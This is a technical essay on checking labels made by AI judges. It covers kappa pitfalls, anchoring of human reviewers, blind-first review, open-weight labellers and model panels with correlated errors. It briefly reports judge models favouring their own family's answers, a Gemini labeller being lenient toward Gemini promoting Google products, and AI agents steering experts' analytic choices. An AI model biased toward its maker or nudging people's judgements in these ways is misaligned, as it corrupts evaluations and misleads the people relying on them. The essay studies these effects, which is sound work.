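| Total | 105 | 0 | 105 |

The judge called every explanation accurate and so missed all three that the author considered inaccurate. Raw agreement is still 102/105, or 97.1%. But the judge chose "accurate" 100% of the time and the author 97.1% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 1 × 0.971 + 0 × 0.029, which is also 0.971. Kappa is therefore

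$$\kappa = \frac{0.971 - 0.971}{1 - 0.971} = 0$$

Three cases are too few for a kappa of 0 to prove that the judge is useless. Missing all three is compatible with a true miss rate as low as 29%. On a separate set of 45 replies that Zhang and Coston chose for their difficulty, the judge agreed with the author on 43 and kappa was 0.65, so both must have found some of the same faults.

Zhang and Coston required a kappa of at least 0.8 when they first validated the judge on older models, and all 20 comparisons passed. On the newer models, several fell below that threshold, but they kept the judge after reviewing the agreement rates, the mix of labels and the individual disagreements. Skewed labels explain some of the low kappas, but not all. The judge and the author agreed on only 16 of 21 replies by one model when labelling whether a reply claimed to predict the intended quantity. On the study's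 main measure, whether the code itself was suitable, they agreed on 104 of 105 replies, with a kappa of 0.95.

Kappa can be negative when agreement is fairly high. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on analysing court decisions, two sets of ratings for the form of summaries matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, but kappa was −0.11. When one rating dominates, chance agreement is almost as high as observed agreement, and a few cases can change kappa a lot.

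Some researchers therefore use other measures. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and reports raw agreement alongside two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. For two categories, PABAK is $2p_o - 1$, which assumes that chance agreement is always one half. AC1 uses a chance term that shrinks as the labels become more skewed. Both measures are more stable than kappa, but for the 105 explanations PABAK would be 0.94 and AC1 0.97, even though the judge caught none of the three faults. This failure is visible in kappa but not in these scores. It is more useful to print the four counts and state that the judge missed all three faults.

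Sampling equal numbers of each verdict avoids the problem. In the workflow study, the judge had passed half of the items, so chance agreement was 0.5 whatever verdicts the human reviewers gave. Their 91% agreement gives a kappa of (0.91 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.82. Like any kappa, this value applies only to the mix of labels in the sample.

### When rejected labels disappear

In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) created data to train and test a guard, a small model that checks whether an AI agent's next action would break a company's policy. A rule might forbid transfers over $500, for example. Claude Sonnet 5 proposed the actions and wrote the labels for both training and testing. A program checked each action against a coded version of the rule, and one person reviewed Sonnet's label for each test case.

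The reviewer discarded the cases that failed instead of correcting them. The test sets shrank as follows:

| Stage | Test cases left |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 2,160 |
| After the program's checks | 1,517 |
| After human review and balancing the two labels | 1,374 |

Discarding cases found to be mislabelled makes the remaining labels more accurate, but it also removes evidence of how often the labeller was wrong. Suppose a labeller gets 100 of 1,000 labels wrong, and a reviewer finds 80 of the errors and discards those cases. The remaining 920 labels are 97.8% accurate. A later check would probably show about 98% agreement, although the labeller was right only 90% of the time. The discarded cases are also likely to be harder, so a guard's score on the rest may be too high.

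In a later check by Shang and colleagues, a reviewer labelled 100 of the surviving cases without seeing the existing labels, and agreed with 98 of them, for a kappa of 0.96. In both disagreements, the action had been labelled a violation and the reviewer judged that it wasn't, and nobody has settled which label was right. The reviewer agreed with the existing labels on all 22 cases from types of environment not used in training, but with so few cases, the true agreement rate there could be as low as 87%.

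Shang and colleagues note that the 98% measures agreement with one reviewer, and that the program and the human review don't make the labels independent of Sonnet 5. Sonnet chose the actions and labelled them, and the first reviewer started from its labels. If a policy could reasonably mean two things and Sonnet's reading seemed acceptable, the reviewer had little reason to object.

The hand check also covered only the test labels. The released training and development data contains 3,036 examples on which both Sonnet and the program gave a verdict. Sonnet accepted 180 of the 1,095 actions that the program marked as violations (16%), but flagged only 11 of the 1,941 that the program allowed (0.6%). The program may be wrong in some of these cases, since people haven't examined them all. Still, the disagreements are lopsided enough to investigate before training on the labels. The 98% from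 the test set doesn't show how good the training labels are, so a developer who wants to know has to check a sample of them.

### What 90% agreement leaves open

For *Peerify*, two annotators trained in computer science each labelled 300 of the claims and discussed their few disagreements. Before the discussion, the kappa between their labels was 0.96. The automated labels agreed with the final human labels on 271 claims (90.3%), with a kappa of 0.87.

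In 20 of the 29 disagreements, the two labels were only one step apart, such as "supported" and "partially supported". One side called a claim supported and the other called it unsupported in only three. Agreement was almost the same for factual claims (90.5%) as for opinions (90.1%). Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues take this as a good sign, because a bias inherited from the labelling models should distort the labels most where the wording leaves room for interpretation. But they add that the similar agreement doesn't rule out a bias that the models and the annotation guidelines share.

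A shared bias of this kind can come from the instructions. If the grading rule for the 3M question wrongly allows a 10% error, the labeller and the reviewers will all accept 1.7 billion dollars and agree perfectly. A hand check can only measure whether people and the model apply a rule in the same way. Someone who will use the judge's verdicts and hasn't read the guidelines is better placed to judge whether the rule is good.

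The 90.3% agreement with people can support only one of *Peerify*'s two sets of labels. Both sets cover the same 800 claims, one based on the authors' replies and the other on the text of the papers, but they match on only 175. If both had agreed with people on 271 of the same 300 claims, they would have matched on at least 242. A person had also settled about 40% of the labels in each set, so if the comparison used those final labels, part of the agreement is between one person and another.

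Agreement between people is the natural standard of comparison. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used five annotators and compares the judge's kappa with the range of kappas across the ten pairs of annotators. A judge whose kappa falls within that range agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other.

Sometimes people agree so little with each other that the task itself is in doubt. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, the kappa between a non-expert and a professional annotation team was 0.17. The kappa between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.60, and every pair of models agreed more than any model did with a person. The models may interpret the label definitions in a way that people don't, so their agreement can't replace a hand check. The researchers plan to use fewer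 labels with clearer criteria, and to measure agreement between people before they score any judge against human labels.

### The MIT experiment on anchoring

Reviewers who see a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how strongly this affects labels, using an experiment at MIT with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

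The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccines and community support during the COVID-19 pandemic. The annotators, whom the researchers hired online, marked which of 20 themes applied to each excerpt, such as mistrust of vaccines or advice from family and friends. Five people labelled every excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Each annotator worked under one of four conditions:

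- no suggestions
- a line under the excerpt that listed GPT-4's themes as "Suggested tags"
- the same line, but with the words "Suggested tags from AI"
- GPT-4's themes already highlighted in the answer form

The researchers repeated the second condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and again with 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston and a different list of themes.

The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators took 54 seconds per annotation without them and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's. The groups with suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which may account for the difference, but the researchers had expected these groups to be faster. In the New York experiments, annotators with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better or worse on simple questions that tested their understanding.

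Their labels moved a long way towards the model's. This table gives the share of GPT-4's themes that the annotators also chose:

| Annotators who had to choose the theme | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Telling people that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent this. Highlighting the suggestions in advance raised unanimity the most and produced the 38% in the last row. Researchers usually treat agreement between annotators as a sign of reliable labels, but here it rose because five people had seen the same suggestion.

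Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the human labels, using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses themes or adds false ones:

| Theme | F1 against unassisted labels | F1 against labels made with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 themes | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Discussion of the post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |

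GPT-4's own labels were the same in both columns, so the whole increase, up to 0.56 for a single theme, came from changes in the human labels. Llama's average rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. The suggestions could also have changed the conclusions of a study based on the labels. Without suggestions, people found only 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, the rarest of the personal motives, compared with 19 when they had suggestions.

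The experiment shows that scoring a model against labels that people made while looking at its answers can greatly overstate how well the model agrees with people who haven't seen them. It doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse. The task was ambiguous, people without suggestions often disagreed, and some suggestions may have drawn annotators' attention to themes they had overlooked.

### Does anchoring matter when there is a key?

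The effect is probably much smaller when answers can be checked against a key. When someone has to decide whether an excerpt is about "trust, rapport and relationships", there may be no fact that settles the question, and a suggestion can easily sway the decision. A reviewer who compares "1.757 billion dollars" with a key of 1,577 million can see that the figures differ, whatever label the model gave.

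Independent reviewers also tend to agree when they have an answer key. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students compared model answers with the correct ones and made a total of 10,800 annotations in about six hours each, or about six seconds per annotation. They agreed closely with one another and with the judge model. The study didn't test anchoring, but a suggested verdict can't change much when reviewers already reach the same verdict on their own.

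The labels that need checking are the exceptions, such as those on the ambiguous and long answers that accounted for most of the disagreements in BERT-as-a-Judge's hand check. On such answers, a reviewer who sees the label may accept it. Reviewers may also pay less attention when nearly every label they see is correct. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a reviewer will typically approve about 30 correct ones for every wrong one.

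It isn't clear that experts would be harder to influence. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that hired online workers may be especially easy to influence, and leave experts to future research. Zhang and Coston cite a later Anthropic study in which expert data analysts worked with AI agents that had randomly assigned preferences about how to do the analysis. The experts followed those preferences in 86% of their choices. These choices were also matters of judgement, so the result applies more to rubrics and essays than to figures from a cash flow statement.

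One small study, however, found little sign of anchoring. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two annotators checked a model's labels for the emotions that Polish texts might evoke. Agreement with the model was between 70% and 80% when the annotators could see its labels. It was only slightly lower when they couldn't, but the work took about 50% longer. The researchers therefore went back to showing the labels and had another 160 texts checked that way. The first round covered only 40 texts, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Still, the task was at least as subjective as the one at MIT, so anchoring evidently isn't equally strong everywhere.

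None of these studies randomly varied whether reviewers with an answer key could see the model's label, so the size of the effect of seeing it on them is unknown. A developer can get a rough idea by flipping 50 labels that blind reviewers have already confirmed, mixing them in with the rest, and counting how many the approving reviewers catch. If they catch 40, the approval check misses about a fifth of the planted errors. Real errors are likely to be harder to spot, because the labeller tends to make them on confusing answers.

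### Judging first and looking afterwards

The model's label can be useful to a reviewer, provided that it comes second. At Duolingo, annotators made their own judgement before they saw the model's output. Gao and colleagues adopted this order because of the evidence on anchoring, including the MIT experiment. Applied to a dataset with answer keys, the procedure has four steps:

1. The reviewer sees the question, key, grading rule and answer, and records a verdict.
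2. The software saves that verdict so that nobody can change it.
3. The reviewer then sees the model's label, with its reasons if it gave any, and may record a second verdict.
4. Someone else settles the cases on which the reviewer and the model still disagree.

The verdicts reviewers give before seeing the model's label provide the agreement rate to report. Their final verdicts are better labels for training. Keeping both also lets us measure how the model influenced the reviewers. If they change 40 verdicts after seeing the model's label, an adjudicator can count how many of those changes were improvements.

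The second look is worthwhile because people miss things. When Gao and colleagues compared their company's original human labels with the revised ones, the features annotators had marked were nearly always there, but for most features the annotators had missed many cases, often about half. In several instances, the model found a feature they had overlooked. For example, annotators hadn't applied the label "vegetarian" to an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

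The person who settles disagreements can also be anchored. In *Peerify*, the adjudicator saw both candidate labels in random order, without the models' names, and could choose a third label instead. The same arrangement works when one label comes from a person, and it prevents the adjudicator from favouring people or models out of habit.

It also helps to decide, before rating starts, how to settle disagreements. In *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026), a study of whether chatbots still follow earlier instructions, one of the two raters led the project and might have been tempted to interpret doubtful cases favourably. To guard against this, the researchers hid the automatic verdicts, recruited an independent second rater, and decided in advance which facts would settle a disagreement. They kept the original labels unchanged and recorded the settled ones alongside them.

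A blind first verdict adds a modest amount of time when there is an answer key. Langner and colleagues found that a blind verdict took 50% longer than approving a label in their task. At that rate, if approving a label takes 20 seconds, 500 answers take about an hour and 25 minutes more. A developer who doesn't have time to check the whole sample blind can check fewer answers that way, which gives a wider interval but avoids a bias of unknown size.

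### What to report about a hand check

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) is a good model in several respects. Its author labelled 200 chatbot replies with the judge's verdicts hidden, and the paper prints all four counts:

| | Human: discloses being an AI | Human: doesn't disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: discloses | 111 | 7 |
| Judge: doesn't disclose | 2 | 80 |

These counts give the agreement (95.5%), kappa (0.91) and both error rates. The paper notes that the nine disagreements aren't necessarily the judge's errors, since nobody determined which label was correct. It also separates the 177 replies that remained in the final dataset from those the author later replaced, because labels on discarded replies can't validate their replacements. The main weakness is that the author did all the hand labelling alone.

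For a dataset of reference-conditioned labels, a paper should report:

- **The reviewers.** How many there were, what they know about the subject, and whether they work on the project.
- **What they saw.** Whether they had the answer key, the grading rule, the model's label and its reasons, and in what order.
- **The sample.** Whether it came from the training labels or the test labels, how the researchers chose it, and the size of each group in the sample and in the full dataset.
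- **The counts.** The full table for each important group, with an interval for the agreement rate and for both error rates.
- **Agreement between people.** The same figures for two reviewers who labelled the same answers independently.
- **Disagreements.** Who settled them, under what rules, and how often the model, the reviewer or the answer key turned out to be wrong.
- **Removed cases.** How many the researchers discarded at each stage, and why.

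Releasing the original verdicts with the dataset lets others recalculate all of this, apply a different grading rule, or have someone with more expertise recheck the disputed answers.

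## Open-weight labellers and panels of models

A developer who wants to rely less on one commercial labeller can replace it with an open-weight model, or have a panel of several models label the same answers. An open-weight labeller stays available and unchanged, but it can make as many mistakes as the commercial one, or more. A panel can catch some of one model's mistakes, but if all its models are commercial, the developer still depends on the companies that provide them.

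### What an open-weight labeller solves

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run the same version for as long as they have the hardware. *VerifiedLab* (2026), in which models check automatically produced records against experts' versions, shows what else to fix or record. The researchers set the randomness to zero, fixed the random seed, and recorded the exact model revision, prompts, software versions and graphics hardware. A developer with such a record can rerun a surprising verdict years later or label new answers by the same standard. A developer who rents an open-weight model from a cloud service loses some of this control, because the service decides how to run the model and may stop offering it.

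Running the model locally also keeps confidential answers and keys in-house. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) used 15 open-weight models to grade 631 German student responses in economics and medicine, because data protection ruled out sending the responses to a commercial provider. On 91 of 103 criteria, the best combination of model and prompt could replace a human rater without lowering the agreement among the raters. This is a best case, since the researchers tried at least about 50 combinations on each task. The test was also easier to pass on some criteria because the raters agreed little with each other. For one question about energy saving, they agreed barely more than chance on whether a response reached a clear conclusion.

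Permission to train on a model's outputs is also usually clearer with open-weight models, though the terms vary. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers gpt-oss and Qwen3, doesn't restrict it. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 allows it, but anyone who distributes the resulting model has to begin its name with "Llama". Newer models from the same developers may have different terms, so it is worth saving the licence for the exact version along with the weights.

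The licence for the labeller doesn't cover the rest of the training example. If a commercial model wrote the candidate answers, its terms still apply to them, and the questions may also have restrictions. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small safety filters on labels from Llama Guard 3, an open-weight filter made by Meta. They took 75,112 prompts from datasets that allow commercial use and 22,332 from datasets that don't. They kept the two groups apart so that they could train one version of each filter for release and another for research only.

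### Preferences and strictness

Open-weight models also favour text like their own. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four model families compare answers from the same families, though no judge compared its own answers. The table shows how often each family's answers won, with ties counted as half:

| Family that wrote the answer | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
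|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

The fair comparison is within a row, because the answers stay the same and only the judge changes. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers about half of the wins, which would look unbiased on its own, but the other judges gave them far fewer. The bias remained about the same size when the researchers accounted for human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons.

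Familiarity explains part of this. The judges gave each word or word fragment about twice as much probability in their own family's answers as in other families' answers, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated bias by 61%. An open-weight model that learned from GPT-4's text could favour GPT-4's style for the same reason. No study seems to have measured this directly, and it isn't inevitable. Qwen2.5-7B, the open-weight assistant in AGDe-Judge, was not especially biased towards GPT-4's answers.

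Open-weight labellers also differ in strictness. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five judges, including Qwen, Gemma and Granite models, scored the answers of two small models trained to coach people on dental hygiene. One model's average correctness score ranged from 0.730 to 0.950 depending on the judge, but the two models' scores never differed by more than 0.036 under the same judge. Switching open-weight labellers halfway through a dataset can therefore harm the labels as much as switching commercial ones.

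### Kimi, Claude and human labels

In September 2026, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues compared two open-weight judges with two commercial ones in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They gave language models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, some deliberately false, and asked for sentences that expressed them. The judges scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the supplied facts, which served as a kind of answer key.

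The researchers scored 540 of the texts by hand and used them to tune the judges' prompt. They then scored another 108 that they had not used for tuning. Weighted kappa, used below, penalizes a disagreement of several points much more than a disagreement of one.

| Judge | Weighted kappa, 540 tuning texts | Weighted kappa, 108 held-out texts | Same score as the human, held-out texts |
|---|---|---|---|
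| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.776 | 0.755 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0.712 | 0.711 | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 0.555 | 0.350 | 48.1% |

Claude agreed most closely with the annotators by weighted kappa, but the researchers had over 100,000 texts to score and considered it far too expensive. They chose Kimi as the best balance of agreement and cost. On the 108 held-out texts, Kimi gave the same score as the annotators 77 times and Claude 76 times. With so few texts, each percentage could be off by about nine points, so this sample can't rank the models in the first four rows, but it is large enough to show that DeepSeek was worse. The researchers had tuned the prompt using DeepSeek, so it may have fitted the tuning texts too closely.

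The choice of judge changed the study's conclusion. DeepSeek's scores showed models being 0.177 points less faithful when the facts were false, while Kimi's showed a difference of only 0.049. Kimi's scores were also biased, exceeding people's by 0.35 points for texts about true facts but by only 0.16 points for texts about false ones. A judge trained on such labels could learn to give higher scores to answers that agree with general knowledge than to answers that correctly report a surprising source. When the researchers ran Kimi again with the same prompt, 8.9% of the texts got a different score, so access to the weights doesn't by itself make labels repeatable.

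In another comparison, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports 98.0% accuracy for the open-weight gpt-oss-120B and 97.1% for GPT-5.5 on a task of classifying answers by accuracy. gpt-oss's lead came entirely from ambiguous items, on which it made 24 errors and GPT-5.5 made 52. On the other items, gpt-oss made 12 errors and GPT-5.5 made one. I'd give more weight to the unambiguous items, since the "correct" label for an ambiguous item is open to dispute.

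These results concern large open-weight models. Smaller ones can be much worse, as Qwen3-14B was on the solar-cell questions even with the key. A developer should therefore test candidates on human labels from the intended task. da Cruz Filho and colleagues chose Llama Guard 3 this way, using a benchmark labelled by people or by models that were not candidates. Agreement with a commercial model is weaker evidence, because two models can rank answers similarly and both be wrong. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) chose Qwen3-32B partly because its scores had a rank correlation of 0.878 with those of GPT-4.1-mini.

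No 2026 study seems to have trained the same judge on labels from a current open-weight model and from a current commercial one, then tested both versions against human judgments. Chang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter judge only on GPT-5's labels, and it agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of answers, ten percentage points more than with people. *JudgeStealer* (2026) measures how well small judges reproduce the verdicts of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but that doesn't measure how well they agree with people. In the closest comparison, the 2025 study behind AGDe-Judge, Mistral-7B did about as well on ordinary tests when trained on Qwen2.5-7B's labels as on GPT-4's. That result is encouraging, but all three models are old.

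### Majority vote

Suppose that three labellers each mislabel 10% of answers, and that their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or all three are:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8\%$$

If the three labellers always make their mistakes on the same answers, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third add cost but no accuracy. Real panels fall in between. The usual measure of this overlap is the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models are wrong on exactly the same answers.

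Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open-weight models. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label for each of 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation $\bar\phi$ was 0.391. A standard formula from survey research converts this into the number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth:

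$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6, so even a panel of a hundred such models would be worth only about 2.5 votes. The accuracy figures are just as disappointing:

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between sentences (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
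| Relation between sentences (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| More plausible explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better of two replies (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

A developer needs human labels to identify the best single judge, so a panel is still useful protection against choosing a bad one. The sentence tasks are unusually ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be a shared reading that most of the 100 people didn't choose. Ambiguity can't fully explain the correlation, though, because it was even higher on RewardBench (0.44), where the answers are more definite. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation on the main task from 0.39 to 0.46.

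Other kinds of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with models built specifically to make decisions and found that the two kinds made correlated errors. The correlation persisted with the vendors' more capable versions.

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, are more positive about voting. Their panel checked 12,726 product descriptions, judging, for example, whether the text confirms that a laptop stand is silver, contradicts it or leaves it open. Seven models, most of them open-weight, each voted with three prompts. The majority verdict from the 21 votes matched the final label 95.0% of the time, and no single combination of model and prompt did better.

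The test favours the panel, though. Every description already had a label from the process that generated it, and when the panel's majority agreed with that label, the researchers accepted it as correct without review. In these cases, which made up 89% of the total, a single model that disagreed with the majority was marked wrong even if it was right. An expert checked 400 of these cases and overturned 12 of the labels, so the distortion is probably modest, but it still weakens the comparison with single models.

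Neither study gave the models an answer key. When labellers have a key, most of their errors should come from long or ambiguous answers, and nobody has established how strongly those errors correlate between models. Errors in the key itself are the worst case for a panel, because every labeller that follows the key will make the same mistake and the vote will be unanimous.

### Panels from one family

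Scarinci and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.53 between votes by the same model with different prompts, and 0.34 between votes by models from different families. By the formula above, three votes from one model are equivalent to about 1.5 independent votes, and three votes from models in different families are equivalent to about 1.8. Three votes matched the final labels 89.9% of the time when they came from one model and 91.8% of the time when they came from different families.

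Two different models from one family are a less extreme case. In Kohli's study, the correlation was 0.437 between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, 0.435 between two Llama 4 models, and 0.389 on average between models from different families. The most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.603. Model family is therefore a poor guide to independence, and developers should measure the correlation on their own human-labelled sample.

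A stronger reason to avoid one-family panels is that voting can't remove a preference that all the members share. Three Qwen labellers would probably all favour answers by Qwen models. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of a panel's verdicts changed when its four model families were no longer represented equally.

Mixed panels also help to expose a biased member, because its labels can be compared with the others'. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to label chatbot replies for manipulative behaviour. The Gemini labeller was more lenient than the other two when judging whether Gemini models promoted Google's products.

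### Weighting judges by predicted reliability

A simple vote treats every judge as equally reliable on every answer. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced Jury-on-Demand, which instead predicts which judges to trust on each answer. The researchers started with ten judges and a set of human scores. For each judge, they trained a small statistical model to predict whether the judge's score would be close to the human one, based on features such as length, readability and topic. For a new answer, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, weighted by that reliability.

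For example, suppose three judges with predicted reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give scores of 5, 4 and 1. The plain average is 3.3, but the weighted average is (0.9 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) / 2.2, or 3.7.

One of the tasks was to score how well the retrieved documents support an answer. These are the rank correlations with human scores, where 1 means the same order:

| Method | Rank correlation |
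|---|---|
| Average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge (gpt-oss-120B) | 0.63 |
| Fixed weights learned from the human scores | 0.65 |
| Jury-on-Demand | 0.68 |

Fixed weights alone account for 0.07 of the 0.10 gained over a plain average on this task, although Li and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to choosing judges separately for each answer. The case for choosing judges separately is stronger on ASQA, a question set where the judges scored how complete the answers were. Jury-on-Demand reached 0.54 there, compared with 0.42 for the best single judge and 0.36 for fixed weights.

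The method needs human scores for every kind of task, and what it learned in one subject carried over only partly to others. It also can't help when all the judges are wrong. Every judge the researchers examined closely did worse on longer answers, and so did the jury.

### Sending disagreements to people

Disagreement within a panel can also show which labels people should check. In *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026), two models from different companies transcribe the same entry from old French medical directories. If they agree on a field, such as a doctor's address, the system accepts their answer. If they differ, a person looks at the page and decides. A second pair of models and another person repeat the process independently, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results.

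On a test page with 380 fields, the four models got between 4.4% and 14.1% of the words wrong. After the first round of human decisions, the error rates for the two pairs were 3.0% and 0.8%, and after the final review the rate was 0.3%. The final reviewer had to correct only 16 fields, but had also made the first-round decisions for one of the pairs. Yi measured accuracy only on this page.

One of the two remaining mistakes shows how a shared error can go undetected. The surname "Taibout" was split across two lines, and Claude and Qwen both read it as "Taitbout", so the system accepted that reading. In the other pair, Llama made the same mistake and Grok made a different one, and the person chose Llama's version. The results from the two pairs then matched, so the final reviewer never saw the name.

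On a larger set of 13,595 fields, the models in each pair agreed on over 85%. The agreement rates for the two pairs had been 80% and 75% before Yi removed 150 of the 210 columns of text, mainly those with too much disagreement. A check of 60 accepted fields found no errors, but the error rate could still be about 5%.

The method is less safe for right-or-wrong labels. Two models that misread a name will often misread it differently, which reveals the problem, but two labellers that are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always agree. Here is what happens when each of two labellers is wrong 10% of the time:

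| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right, label accepted | 81% | 84.5% | 90% |
| They disagree, a person decides | 18% | 11% | 0% |
| Both wrong, label accepted | 1% | 4.5% | 10% |

As the labellers' errors become more alike, people have less to review and the labels get worse. A developer who watched only the rate of agreement would think the labellers were improving.

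People should therefore also check some of the labels on which the models agree. In Kohli's study, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. By contrast, Scarinci and colleagues found no errors in a sample of 100 unanimous labels. They found 12 errors in a sample of 300 labels on which the vote was split but the majority matched the original label.

Letting the panel overrule existing labels is also risky. In *SynthAVE*, the panel's majority contradicted the original label 1,416 times, and an expert decided each case. Judging by the paper's figures, the panel was right in 786 of these cases, the original label in 470, and neither in 160. Automatically adopting the panel's verdict would therefore have replaced 470 correct labels with wrong ones.

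## Making limited human judgement go further

A panel saves people time by sending them only the answers its models disagree on. Researchers have proposed several other forms of scalable human oversight, which here means getting reliable labels for more answers, or harder ones, than people could grade unaided. Most give people a job other than grading answers one at a time.

### Writing keys instead of grades

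A labeller can use an answer key for every later answer to the same question, whereas a grade applies to only one answer. In the finance benchmark by Krumdick and colleagues, each question and its key took about an hour to create, clean and verify. Their released data also include a time for each grade, with a median of 276 across the 47 grades in the online preview. The times have no stated unit, but if they are in seconds, the median grade took about 4.6 minutes, and a question and its key took about as long as 13 grades.

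If 36 models answer each question, as for BERT-as-a-Judge, an expert would need about 2.8 hours per question to grade all the answers by hand. Writing the key takes one hour, and the key can also be used to grade future models. The true saving is probably larger, because the graders had the key in front of them and would have been slower without it, and because the hour includes inventing the question. Grading by hand takes less time for a question that only a few models will ever answer.

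If experts only confirm answer keys drafted by a model, that model should be different from the one that labels the data. Krumdick and colleagues warn that a judge favours its own answers more when it also wrote the reference answer.

The weakness of this method is that one mistaken answer key can spoil the labels on all 36 answers, while a mistaken grade spoils only one. The blogger theagenticanalyst, in *finance ai benchmarks are misleading*, reports problems in 12% of the public questions in BigFinanceBench, although a second specialist had verified every answer. In one case, under the reference answer, a fund's managers were paid more than the fund had earned. The 12% is one analyst's count, but it suggests that some of the time saved on grading should go into rechecking the keys.

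When a question has no single correct answer, experts can write grading criteria instead. *PRBench*, a benchmark of legal and financial work, has 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria from 182 professionals, or about 18 per task. A judge can then check each criterion separately, but it will probably miss any fault the criteria don't cover.

### Grading a sample and having a model label the rest

A developer can also have experts grade a small sample, then use those grades to tune a model that labels everything else. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, is unusually open about a dataset made this way. The dataset contains 54 directories of source code, with scores from 1 to 5 for qualities such as readability. Senior engineers scored 15 and settled their disagreements by consensus. Wahi tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, then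 used it to label the other 39.

The average error of 0.3 comes from the same 15 directories that Wahi used for tuning, so the model may have done worse on the other 39. Even an error of 0.3 can mean that the model is off by a full point on three directories in ten.

Wahi also tuned a judge's prompt on the 15 directories. The judge gave exactly the engineers' score for 80% of them (12 of 15), but matched only 51.9% of the labels on all 54 (28 of 54). It therefore matched only about 16 of the 39 model-made labels (41%). Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning that the prompt suited those 15 directories too closely. But some of the 39 model-made labels may also be wrong, and telling the two explanations apart would require human scores for some of those directories. The sample is also small, since 12 matches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate from 55% to 93%.

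The paper's main argument is that a model's verdict should never be the final authority, and Wahi admits that this dataset breaks the rule. Wahi says the alternative was no benchmark at all. That is a fair reason, but relying on a model's labels limits what the benchmark can measure. For example, having the judge write its reasons before its score raised its agreement with the labels from 23 directories to 28. Since most of the labels came from a model, the judge may have come to agree more with that model but not with the engineers. It is also easy to forget where the labels came from, and a later passage in Wahi's paper calls all 54 directories "expert-labeled".

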